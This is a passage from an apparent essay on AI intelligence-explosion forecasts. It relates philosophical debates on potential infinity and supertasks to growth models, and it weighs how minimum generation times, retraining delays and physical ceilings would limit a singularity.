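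Aristotle also separated infinity by division from infinity by addition. We can keep dividing a length forever, but Aristotle denied that a physical magnitude could grow past every finite size, even potentially, because he thought any size a thing can potentially have is one it can actually have. A finite-time growth law involves both kinds of infinity, because the time left before t* can be divided forever while capability increases without limit. Aristotle would have accepted the endless division. He might have accepted the endless increase if capability is a number, such as a count of researchers, but not if it is a physical size.

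Aristotle's first answer to Zeno was that time and distance divide in the same way. Half the distance takes half the time, so the runner has infinitely many stretches of time in which to cover infinitely many stretches of ground. Modern arithmetic supports this answer, because those stretches of time have a finite sum, as the doubling times do.

Aristotle later decided that this answered Zeno without settling the underlying problem, because someone could ask the same question about time alone. Before an hour can pass, half of it must pass, then half of the remainder, and so on. His second answer was that the halfway points exist only potentially. If a runner stops at a mark, the mark becomes the end of one run and the beginning of another. Otherwise the runner makes a single run, which could be divided anywhere but hasn't been.

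The first answer explains how infinitely many generations could fit into a finite time, as Ord's Zeno condition requires. The second answer doesn't explain this, because each generation actually ends before the next begins.

### Stating the distinction with possibility

Some modern philosophers doubt that potential infinity is a distinct idea. Karl-Georg Niebergall argued that attempts to define it collapse into either the finite or the actually infinite. Linnebo and Shapiro (2019), in *Actual and Potential Infinity*, reply with modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. They express the view that the natural numbers are only potentially infinite in two statements:

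□∀m ◇∃n SUCC(m, n)

¬◇∀m ∃n SUCC(m, n)

Here □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly" and SUCC(m, n) means that n is the next number after m. The first statement means that every number that exists at any stage could have a successor. The second means that there can be no stage at which every number already has one. Someone who believes in an actual infinity of numbers asserts ∀m ∃n SUCC(m, n), without ◇.

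The same two statements can describe generations of AI. However many generations have finished, another could finish, but there could never be a stage at which all of them have.

Linnebo and Shapiro prove that adding these references to possibility leaves ordinary first-order logic unchanged, as long as each statement about particular numbers keeps its truth value as more numbers come into existence. Both sides can therefore do the same elementary arithmetic and will agree, for example, that a million-fold rise takes 20 doublings. They disagree only about whether an infinite sequence could be complete.

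Potentialists (those who accept only potential infinity, at least for some processes) also disagree among themselves. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A liberal potentialist thinks it is already true or false. A strict potentialist thinks it is true or false only if something at a finite stage makes it so. A counterexample would make it false, but checking numbers one at a time would never make it true.

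The claim that a growth law will hold at every level before t* has the same structure, which also shows why no record of past generations can establish it. In the mathematical model, the law holds at every level by assumption, but a laboratory would need some other guarantee that it holds.

### Cantor's reply

For most of history, mathematicians and philosophers generally accepted potential infinity but not actual infinity. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss protested in 1831 against treating an infinite magnitude as something complete. Later in the century, Georg Cantor reversed this view by developing a theory of infinite sets and their sizes. He held that every potential infinity "presupposes an actual infinite" if mathematicians are to use it rigorously.

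Cantor reasoned that a quantity can vary only over a range of values that is already fixed. The statement that another doubling can still finish in time, however close the clock is to t*, covers every moment before t*. For a Cantorian, those moments already form a complete infinite set, and "can always continue" makes sense only because of that set.

Linnebo and Shapiro think Cantor's view now dominates, but it has always had opponents. *Predicativism as a Form of Potentialism* quotes Henri Poincaré's complaint that the Cantorians forgot that there is no actual infinity and "have fallen into contradiction". Set theorists later removed the known contradictions by choosing axioms more carefully. Constructivists, who accept only mathematical objects that someone could construct, still reject completed infinite sets. *Varieties of Potentialism* (Hamkins, 2023) describes the classical form of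 potentialism, in which we can have as many numbers as we like but never finish constructing them.

A potentialist can answer Cantor that a rule is enough, since "add 1" determines what comes after any number without all the numbers having to exist first. Cantor accepted that some collections, such as all his infinite ordinal numbers, can't exist as a finished whole, although he thought the natural numbers could.

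I think neither side's mathematics settles what could happen in a laboratory.

A Cantorian can accept that every hour contains an infinite set of moments and still deny that anyone could carry out infinitely many redesigns within an hour. A traditional potentialist has to deny that anyone could do this, whatever the laws of physics are. But other potentialists hold that all the natural numbers could be generated, and that only some larger process, such as forming sets, could never finish.

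### One date for every number of steps

Exponential and finite-time growth both eventually complete N steps, however large N is, but only finite-time growth does so before a fixed date that is the same for every N. If capability doubles once a year, N doublings take N years, so a larger N needs a later date. In the p = 2 example, the first N doublings finish at t = 1 − 1/2^N, which is always before t = 1.

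Under exponential growth, any finite number of improvement steps will be complete by some date, but the date depends on the number. Under finite-time growth, there is a single date by which every finite number of steps will be complete.

| Claim | Exponential growth | Finite-time growth |
|---|---|---|
| For every N, there is a time by which N steps are complete | True | True |
| There is one date before which, for every N, N steps are complete | False | True |
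| There is a moment before that date at which infinitely many steps are complete | No such date | False |

The last row shows why the infinity looks potential from any moment before t*. But if the law holds through every moment before t*, then unless time itself stops, t* arrives and every step in the sequence is in the past, so the infinity has become actual. If the steps are generations, infinitely many separate acts have been completed, which makes the sequence a supertask.

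Some philosophers believe that past, present and future are equally real. For them, exponential growth that never ended would also contain infinitely many actual steps, but unlike finite-time growth, it would have no date by which all of them had happened. Whether there is such a date also depends on the clock, because in Hutter's p = 2 case, t* never comes on the machine's own clock.

Anyone who thinks supertasks are impossible can therefore conclude, without knowing any physics, that a law requiring infinitely many generations before t* must fail before t*. But the law could fail after ten generations or ten billion, so this argument is no objection to a forecast of a high finite level.

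### Thomson's lamp

One quick argument against supertasks is that nobody could complete an infinite sequence of steps, because it has no last step. The philosopher Max Black argued this way about Zeno's runner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) explains that "complete" can mean performing a final step or performing every step. A finite task that is complete in one sense is also complete in the other. An infinite sequence can't be complete in the first sense, but that doesn't show that it can't be complete in the second.

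The philosopher James Thomson, who introduced the word "super-task", offered a more ingenious argument in *Tasks and Super-Tasks* (1954). He imagined a lamp with a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp is off at first. Someone presses the button, taking one minute over the first press, half a minute over the second, a quarter over the third and so on, so that after two minutes they have pressed it infinitely many times. The lamp must then be either on or off, but Thomson argued that it can be neither. It can't be on, because they never turned it on without turning it off again. It can't be off, because after first turning it on, they never turned it off without turning it on again.

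Benacerraf (1962), in *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*, replied that the argument is invalid. Thomson's reasons apply only to moments before the two minutes are up. Each time the lamp is turned on, it is turned off again before the end, and vice versa, but this doesn't determine its state at two minutes. Benacerraf imagined Aladdin and Bernard both following the instructions perfectly. Aladdin's lamp is on at two minutes and Bernard's is off, and neither outcome contradicts the instructions.

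In a parallel case with numbers, he labeled 1/2 "foul", 1/4 "fair", 1/8 "foul" and so on forever. The sequence approaches zero, but the labels don't determine whether zero is fair or foul. That is no reason to think the sequence is contradictory.

John Earman and John Norton later described a lamp that has a definite final state. A metal ball bounces on a metal plate, and each bounce takes half as long as the one before, so the ball is at rest on the plate after two minutes. The lamp finishes on if contact between the ball and plate completes its circuit, and off if contact breaks the circuit. In both cases the lamp switches infinitely many times.

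Gwiazda reports in *Two concepts of completing an infinite number of tasks* that most people think Benacerraf's reply succeeded, and Math Lair's *Supertasks* adds that Thomson conceded most of it. McLaughlin (1998) disagrees. He uses internal set theory, a non-standard way of treating the infinitely small, to derive a contradiction from the lamp, and concludes that space and time would appear granular at some scale. His result depends on that framework, whereas Thomson had hoped to find a contradiction in the idea of a supertask itself.

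Benacerraf didn't claim to have shown that supertasks are possible. He suspected that we could never describe a situation in which we would be justified in believing that one had taken place, partly because we can't detect intervals below a certain length. Suppose that each generation takes half as long as the one before and the whole sequence takes a year. A clock that can't register intervals shorter than a nanosecond could time only the first 54 generations. Its records would be the same whether the sequence then stopped or went through infinitely many more generations.

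Benacerraf compared supertasks to thinking robots, which people in 1962 also found hard to describe. He allowed that someone might one day describe a supertask convincingly.

### What would exist at t*?

His reply to Thomson also applies to growth equations, whose solutions are defined only before t*. Extending the formula 1/(1 − t) past that date doesn't help, because it gives a capability of −1 at t = 2. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the world must be in some definite state when a supertask ends, however hard that state is to specify. To find out what that state would be, we need information that the growth law doesn't contain.

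José Benardete's accelerating spaceship is a close physical parallel. Suppose a ship travels at 2 kilometres a minute for half a minute, then at 4 for a quarter of a minute, then at 8 for an eighth, and so on. It covers one kilometre in each stage, so within a minute it passes every finite distance. At the end of the minute it cannot be anywhere, because it has already passed every place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case by Jon Pérez Laraudogoitia, in which infinitely many colliding particles all disappear from space after one second. Classical mechanics, which has no speed limit, permits this.

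Another puzzle, by John Littlewood and Sheldon Ross, shows that even complete knowledge of A before t* may not determine its value at t*. They used balls in a jar, but the same reasoning works for AI systems. Suppose the first generation starts systems 1 to 10 and shuts down system 1. The second starts systems 11 to 20 and shuts down system 2, and so on. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the number of running systems exceeds every finite level before t*, since it rises by nine each time. But every system is shut down at some point before t*, so if none restarts, none is running at t*.

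If each generation in a second laboratory shuts down the newest system instead of the oldest, the number running is the same as in the first laboratory at every moment until t*. But systems 1 to 9, 11 to 19 and so on are never shut down, so the second laboratory has infinitely many AI systems running at t*, whereas the first has none.

A similar problem affects Yudkowsky's halving series. Every computer in it has a finite speed. If each one shuts down when its successor starts, none is running when the four years end. An infinitely fast computer would have to be an additional machine that arrives after all the others. Benacerraf called a supertask with one more task at the end a "super-duper-task", and argued that describing the supertask doesn't describe the extra task. In the halving series, each computer builds the next. The series has no last computer that could build an infinitely fast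 one, so the self-improvement loop doesn't explain who or what would build it.

### Dividing a path and redesigning a machine

If Zeno's runner completes infinitely many stretches in every race, supertasks might seem commonplace. The mathematician Hermann Weyl suggested that anyone who accepts that the runner does this should also accept that a machine could carry out infinitely many operations in a finite time.

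According to Benacerraf, Thomson thought this confused two senses of completing infinitely many journeys. In the first sense, a runner completes them simply by covering the whole course, and so every stretch of it, which is just another way to describe a single run and takes no extra effort. In the second sense, the only one Thomson considered absurd, the runner makes infinitely many separate journeys, each with its own beginning and end.

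Adolf Grünbaum examined a case in between, a "staccato" run with a pause after each stretch. The runner moves at twice the steady runner's speed, covers half the course in a quarter of an hour, and then rests for a quarter of an hour. The next stretch and the next rest take an eighth of an hour each, and so on. The runner finishes in an hour after infinitely many separate runs, never exceeding that speed. So separate steps alone don't make the task absurd.

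There is a further difference between running and redesign, which is the amount that each step involves.

| Process | Are the steps separate acts? | Size of each step | Total after infinitely many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady run | No | Half the previous distance | One course |
| Staccato run | Yes | Half the previous distance | One course |
| Thomson's lamp | Yes | One press | Infinitely many presses |
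| Yudkowsky's halving series | Yes | Two subjective years of work | Infinite work |

In the staccato run, each stretch is shorter than the last in both distance and time, so the runner needs only an ordinary speed. Yudkowsky's computers do the same amount of work in each generation but in less and less time, so their speed has to rise without limit. Redesign would resemble the staccato run only if the work needed fell so quickly from one generation to the next that the total stayed finite. Thorstad's evidence that ideas become harder to find suggests that the work needed would rise instead.

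The continuous equation is closer to the steady run. In the p = 2 example, 1/A falls at a constant rate from 1 to 0, and each doubling of capability covers half of what remains. The doublings are divisions of one smooth change, as in Aristotle's second answer, so completing them all requires no separate acts. But while a runner can stand at the finish line, 1/A can reach zero only if it measures something that can be zero, as an error rate can but a computer's time per operation cannot.

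General relativity might allow a supertask that proceeds at a steady pace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes spacetimes in which Alice and Bob part and Bob's journey lasts forever on his own clock, but a signal sent from any point on it can reach Alice before a fixed, finite time on hers. Bob could test Goldbach's conjecture one number at a time and signal only if he found a counterexample. If Alice had heard nothing by that time, she would know that the conjecture was true. The infinity would then be complete for Alice, although it would always remain potential for Bob.

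If Bob ran an AI laboratory instead, every generation could take a month on his clock, and Alice could receive the design of any generation she chose. She still couldn't receive a final design, because there wouldn't be one. Physicists don't know whether our universe could contain such a region. Every spacetime of this kind has a "naked singularity", and the physicist Roger Penrose conjectured that no physically reasonable spacetime contains one.

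Measured by a single clock, the acts in a supertask must become arbitrarily short. Benacerraf thought supertasks could be proved contradictory by showing that the meaning of "task" sets a minimum duration, though he doubted that it does. Ord's argument requires only a minimum time for each pass through the AI research loop, not one that follows from the meaning of "task".

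## How short a step can be: retraining, chip factories and physics

A minimum generation time for AI research, called a step-time floor, would have to come from the work itself or from the physical world. Under Ord's theorem, any floor rules out a singularity, but a floor of a microsecond would lead to a very different future from a floor of a year. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops he describes take anywhere from seconds to decades.

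### From scaffolds to chip factories

The quickest step is redesigning a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools. An AI might do this in seconds. At ten seconds per redesign, it could complete more than three million a year. Ord doubts that this would improve the AI much, because the model inside the scaffold stays the same and the possible improvements would soon run out.

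Changing the model takes longer. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, fine-tunes its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good.

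A five-hour loop can run 1,753 times a year. If each run made a model 1 per cent better and the gains compounded, it would be 38 million times better after a year. Jackson and colleagues report much smaller gains for Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent.

A better Composer doesn't shorten the next cycle either, because the company still has to wait for its users, who currently react within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect AI agents to take on longer tasks, with people checking the results every few hours or less often, so greater capability could lengthen this loop. According to Cursor, Composer 2.5 uses the same pretrained base model as Composer 2, so much of the system can stay fixed while the fine-tuning changes.

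Replacing the base model takes months. Epoch AI lists training times of 90 days for xAI's Grok 3 and 133 days for LG's EXAONE 4.0, both released in 2025. A generation takes longer than its training run, because researchers first have to run experiments to find improvements worth including. The gap between public releases is a poor measure of generation time, since companies work on several models at once and can use a new model in their own research before releasing it.

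Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company would do better to wait for improved algorithms and chips.

A short calculation shows where the nine months come from. Suppose that algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, and that a run keeps the methods and chips it started with. The result of a run of length d that ends on a given date is then proportional to

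d × e^(−gd)

A training run that must end by a given date has more time to compute if it starts earlier, but it then misses later improvements in algorithms and chips. If those improvements compound continuously at a rate g, the run that achieves the most has length 1/g. On Epoch AI's figures, algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective, a combined factor of 4.05. The best length is therefore 1/ln 4.05 years, or about 8.6 months.

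If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best length for a training run would be about six weeks. Faster AI research would therefore give companies a reason to shorten their training runs. Until now, they have mostly used efficiency gains to train more capable models.

The hardware loops are slower still. A better chip design helps AI research only after a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps that together usually take months, and a new factory takes years to build. Ord's longest example is developing a successor to EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. He expects this to take decades. He thinks AI could shorten any of these loops substantially, but that each would eventually reach a minimum length.

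### Would retraining block a software explosion?

If software improves tenfold in a few months, a three-month training run is a serious delay. Tom Davidson examines this problem in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

He first considers the case without retraining. On his median estimates, once AI does all AI research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

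He then divides each generation into two stages, improving the software and training a new AI with it. To double the overall pace, a company has to halve the length of each stage. The five software doublings halve the first stage. With a sixth, the company can train an equally capable AI with half the compute, which halves the training time. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

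In the growth equation, this lowers the exponent p from 1.2 to about 1.17. Progress still accelerates because p is above 1, and Davidson estimates that the acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer. Retraining has a larger effect in the fastest scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every software doubling, retraining means that two software doublings are needed to double the pace, and p falls from 2 to 1.5.

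Davidson also built spreadsheet models, which gave longer delays. When AI takes over the research in these models, software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
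|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the spreadsheets with a 100-day training run, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 per cent longer in the first analysis. The estimates differ because the first analysis assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while these spreadsheets assume that full automation arrives before any company has done so.

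Davidson tentatively concludes that retraining wouldn't stop software progress from accelerating, but that an explosion would probably take more than ten months. It could take less time if training runs already took a month or less, or if developers found large improvements that don't require retraining, such as ways to run existing models more efficiently.

In the version of Davidson's spreadsheets with retraining, half the compute goes to research and the other half continuously trains the same AI. Extra training makes that AI more productive immediately, so the model leaves out the wait for a new AI to be trained from scratch. The infinity in the spreadsheets therefore does not show that generations can become arbitrarily short. If every improvement took at least a day, capability would never become infinite. Davidson himself says that real AI would reach some other limit first.

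In Davidson's first analysis, only one software doubling in six goes towards faster training. Getting a 100-day training run below one day takes seven halvings, so it requires 42 software doublings. If software has only 20 doublings left before it reaches its limits, the run never gets shorter than about ten days. This assumes a company can split the training among enough chips working in parallel. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if it can't.

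Davidson argues that progress can accelerate despite retraining, which seems reasonable for a limited number of doublings. Eth and Davidson similarly suggest that better algorithms could make training runs progressively faster. Ord asks instead whether the acceleration can continue forever. He expects training time to reach a minimum that further research can't reduce, which would end the acceleration without undoing the progress already made.

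### What a floor does to the growth curve

The effect of a minimum step time is easiest to see in the halving series that Yudkowsky spelled out and Ord credits to Solomonoff. The first generation takes two years to double computing speed, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and the series reaches a singularity after four years. After seven halvings, a generation would take 5.7 days. If no generation can take less than a week, generations stop getting shorter at that point and speed grows exponentially, at 52 doublings a year.

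The next table compares different floors.

| Shortest possible generation | Speed at four years, as a multiple of the start | When speed has risen a million-fold | Doublings a year once the floor applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | No finite value | 2 minutes before four years | – |
| 1 second | 134 million | 2 minutes before four years | 32 million |
| 1 day | 2,048 | 9 days after | 365 |
| 1 week | 256 | 80 days after | 52 |
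| 3 months | 32 | 3.75 years after | 4 |
| 1 year | 8 | 17 years after | 1 |

If every improvement step must take at least one second, the singularity disappears, but the forecast of a million-fold rise doesn't change. A minimum of one week delays that rise by less than three months. Only a minimum as long as today's training runs changes the forecast by years.

If speed kept doubling 52 times a year, it would rise about 4.5 × 10^15-fold in twelve months. Even growth this fast is exponential, with no t*.

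Once generations reach their minimum length, growth is exponential only if each one multiplies capability by the same factor. If each adds the same amount, capability grows linearly. If the percentage gains keep increasing, growth stays super-exponential, as in Ord's loop with monthly generations and f(A) = A².

### Ord's phases of an explosion

Ord considers a constant percentage gain plausible and uses it to describe an explosion in phases. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI does more of the work, generations get shorter, approaching machine speed, and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential.

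That phase ends when generation times approach their minimum. With research fully automated, capability keeps growing for a while as a much faster exponential, then levels off as it nears a ceiling.

Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. With no minimum time per generation, this loop has a singularity after ten years. If each generation must take at least a week, the loop completes 38 generations in 9.8 years and then continues at 52 a year. If the minimum is three months, it completes 14 generations in 7.7 years and then continues at four a year.

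The super-exponential phase therefore makes growth 52 times as fast in the first case and four times as fast in the second. The two histories are identical for the first 14 generations, so a researcher could fit a curve to them perfectly and still not know which machine-speed exponential was coming, or that one was coming at all.

Ord thinks a super-exponential model could still be useful while generation times are falling steadily. He expects the change to be less abrupt than in this example, with the growth rate rising more and more slowly as it approaches the machine-speed rate.

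### Ceilings on capability

A floor limits how quickly capability can rise, but not how high. Ord gives several reasons why it might stop rising:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems.
- Intelligence may depend on resources such as energy, and our solar system has only one star.
- The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer.
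- The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack information that AI needs, especially context and knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it much earlier.

Which of these comes first affects what an explosion would produce. An explosion might stop far short of the limits of intelligence itself, and different explosions might stop at different levels. Ord notes that people sometimes assume an explosion would stop only at those limits, and so treat the result as perfectly rational or all-knowing.

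The limit on training data is disputed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that developers now depend on people for high-quality data, and that AI smarter than any human would have to produce better data itself. It predicts that this need will slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. That argument is convincing where AI can check its results, as in mathematics, but less so for the unspoken and contextual knowledge Ord is concerned about.

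To model a ceiling, Ord subtracts a term that is negligible at first and eventually cancels growth. For the p = 2 example, one such equation is

dA/dt = A² − A⁴/10^12

Capability can't exceed one million, the level at which the two terms are equal, so it is still finite at the original t*. If A starts at 1 and time is in years, capability reaches half its ceiling about 46 seconds before t* and 99 per cent about 52 seconds after. A ceiling alone can therefore leave almost all of the explosion, including its date, unchanged, whereas a long floor spreads the same rise over months or years.

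### How far away are the limits of physics?

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated one physical ceiling in 2000. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, uses a result from quantum mechanics that a system with average energy E can perform at most

2E/(πħ)

elementary operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. One kilogram of matter has an energy mc² of about 9 × 10^16 joules, so a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5.4258 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise the total, because each component then has less energy and runs more slowly.

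Lloyd cautions that people may never build a computer that reaches this limit. In ordinary computers, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the particles and isn't used for computing. Limits on manufacturing, cooling or cost could stop progress much earlier.

Even so, the physical limit is few doublings away. Davidson's spreadsheets start with an AI that took 10^29 arithmetic operations to train over 100 days, or about 1.2 × 10^22 a second. If each arithmetic operation needs ten thousand elementary operations, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer is about 82 doublings faster than the whole training cluster. At 52 doublings a year, the cluster would match it in 19 months. Growth at that rate couldn't last for decades on a fixed amount of matter.

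Physics also limits how short a generation can be, but the limits are extremely small. If Lloyd's one-litre computer were a cube, light would take a third of a nanosecond to cross it, so no generation that needs to send a signal across it could be shorter. The halving series would break this limit after 58 halvings. After about 170, each generation would be shorter than the Planck time, roughly 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to stop working. Neither limit would affect a forecast of 20 doublings. Training runs and factories will probably affect growth long before either limit does.

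### Decades of progress in a year

A floor on the time per generation that rules out a singularity can still permit the tenfold acceleration that Ord considers dangerous. If human researchers make software about three times as efficient each year, a decade of their progress is about 16 doublings. If each AI generation doubled efficiency and took 23 days, AI could make that decade of progress in a year. With a one-week floor, it could make about 33 years of progress in a year.

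Three-month generations could also deliver a decade of progress in a year, but each generation would have to make software 16 times as efficient. So even if training can't take less than three months, progress could still be unmanageable. Whether it is manageable also depends on how much efficiency each generation gains and how many doublings remain before a ceiling.

Governments or companies could also impose a minimum time between generations. Ord's possible restrictions on self-improvement include enforced pauses at particular levels of capability and limits on how much capability may rise each month. A compulsory month between generations would rule out a singularity, as a physical limit would, for as long as everyone obeyed it. But if each generation still produced three doublings, AI would make almost 23 years of progress in a year. To prevent that, the rule would also have to limit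 the size of each generation's gains.
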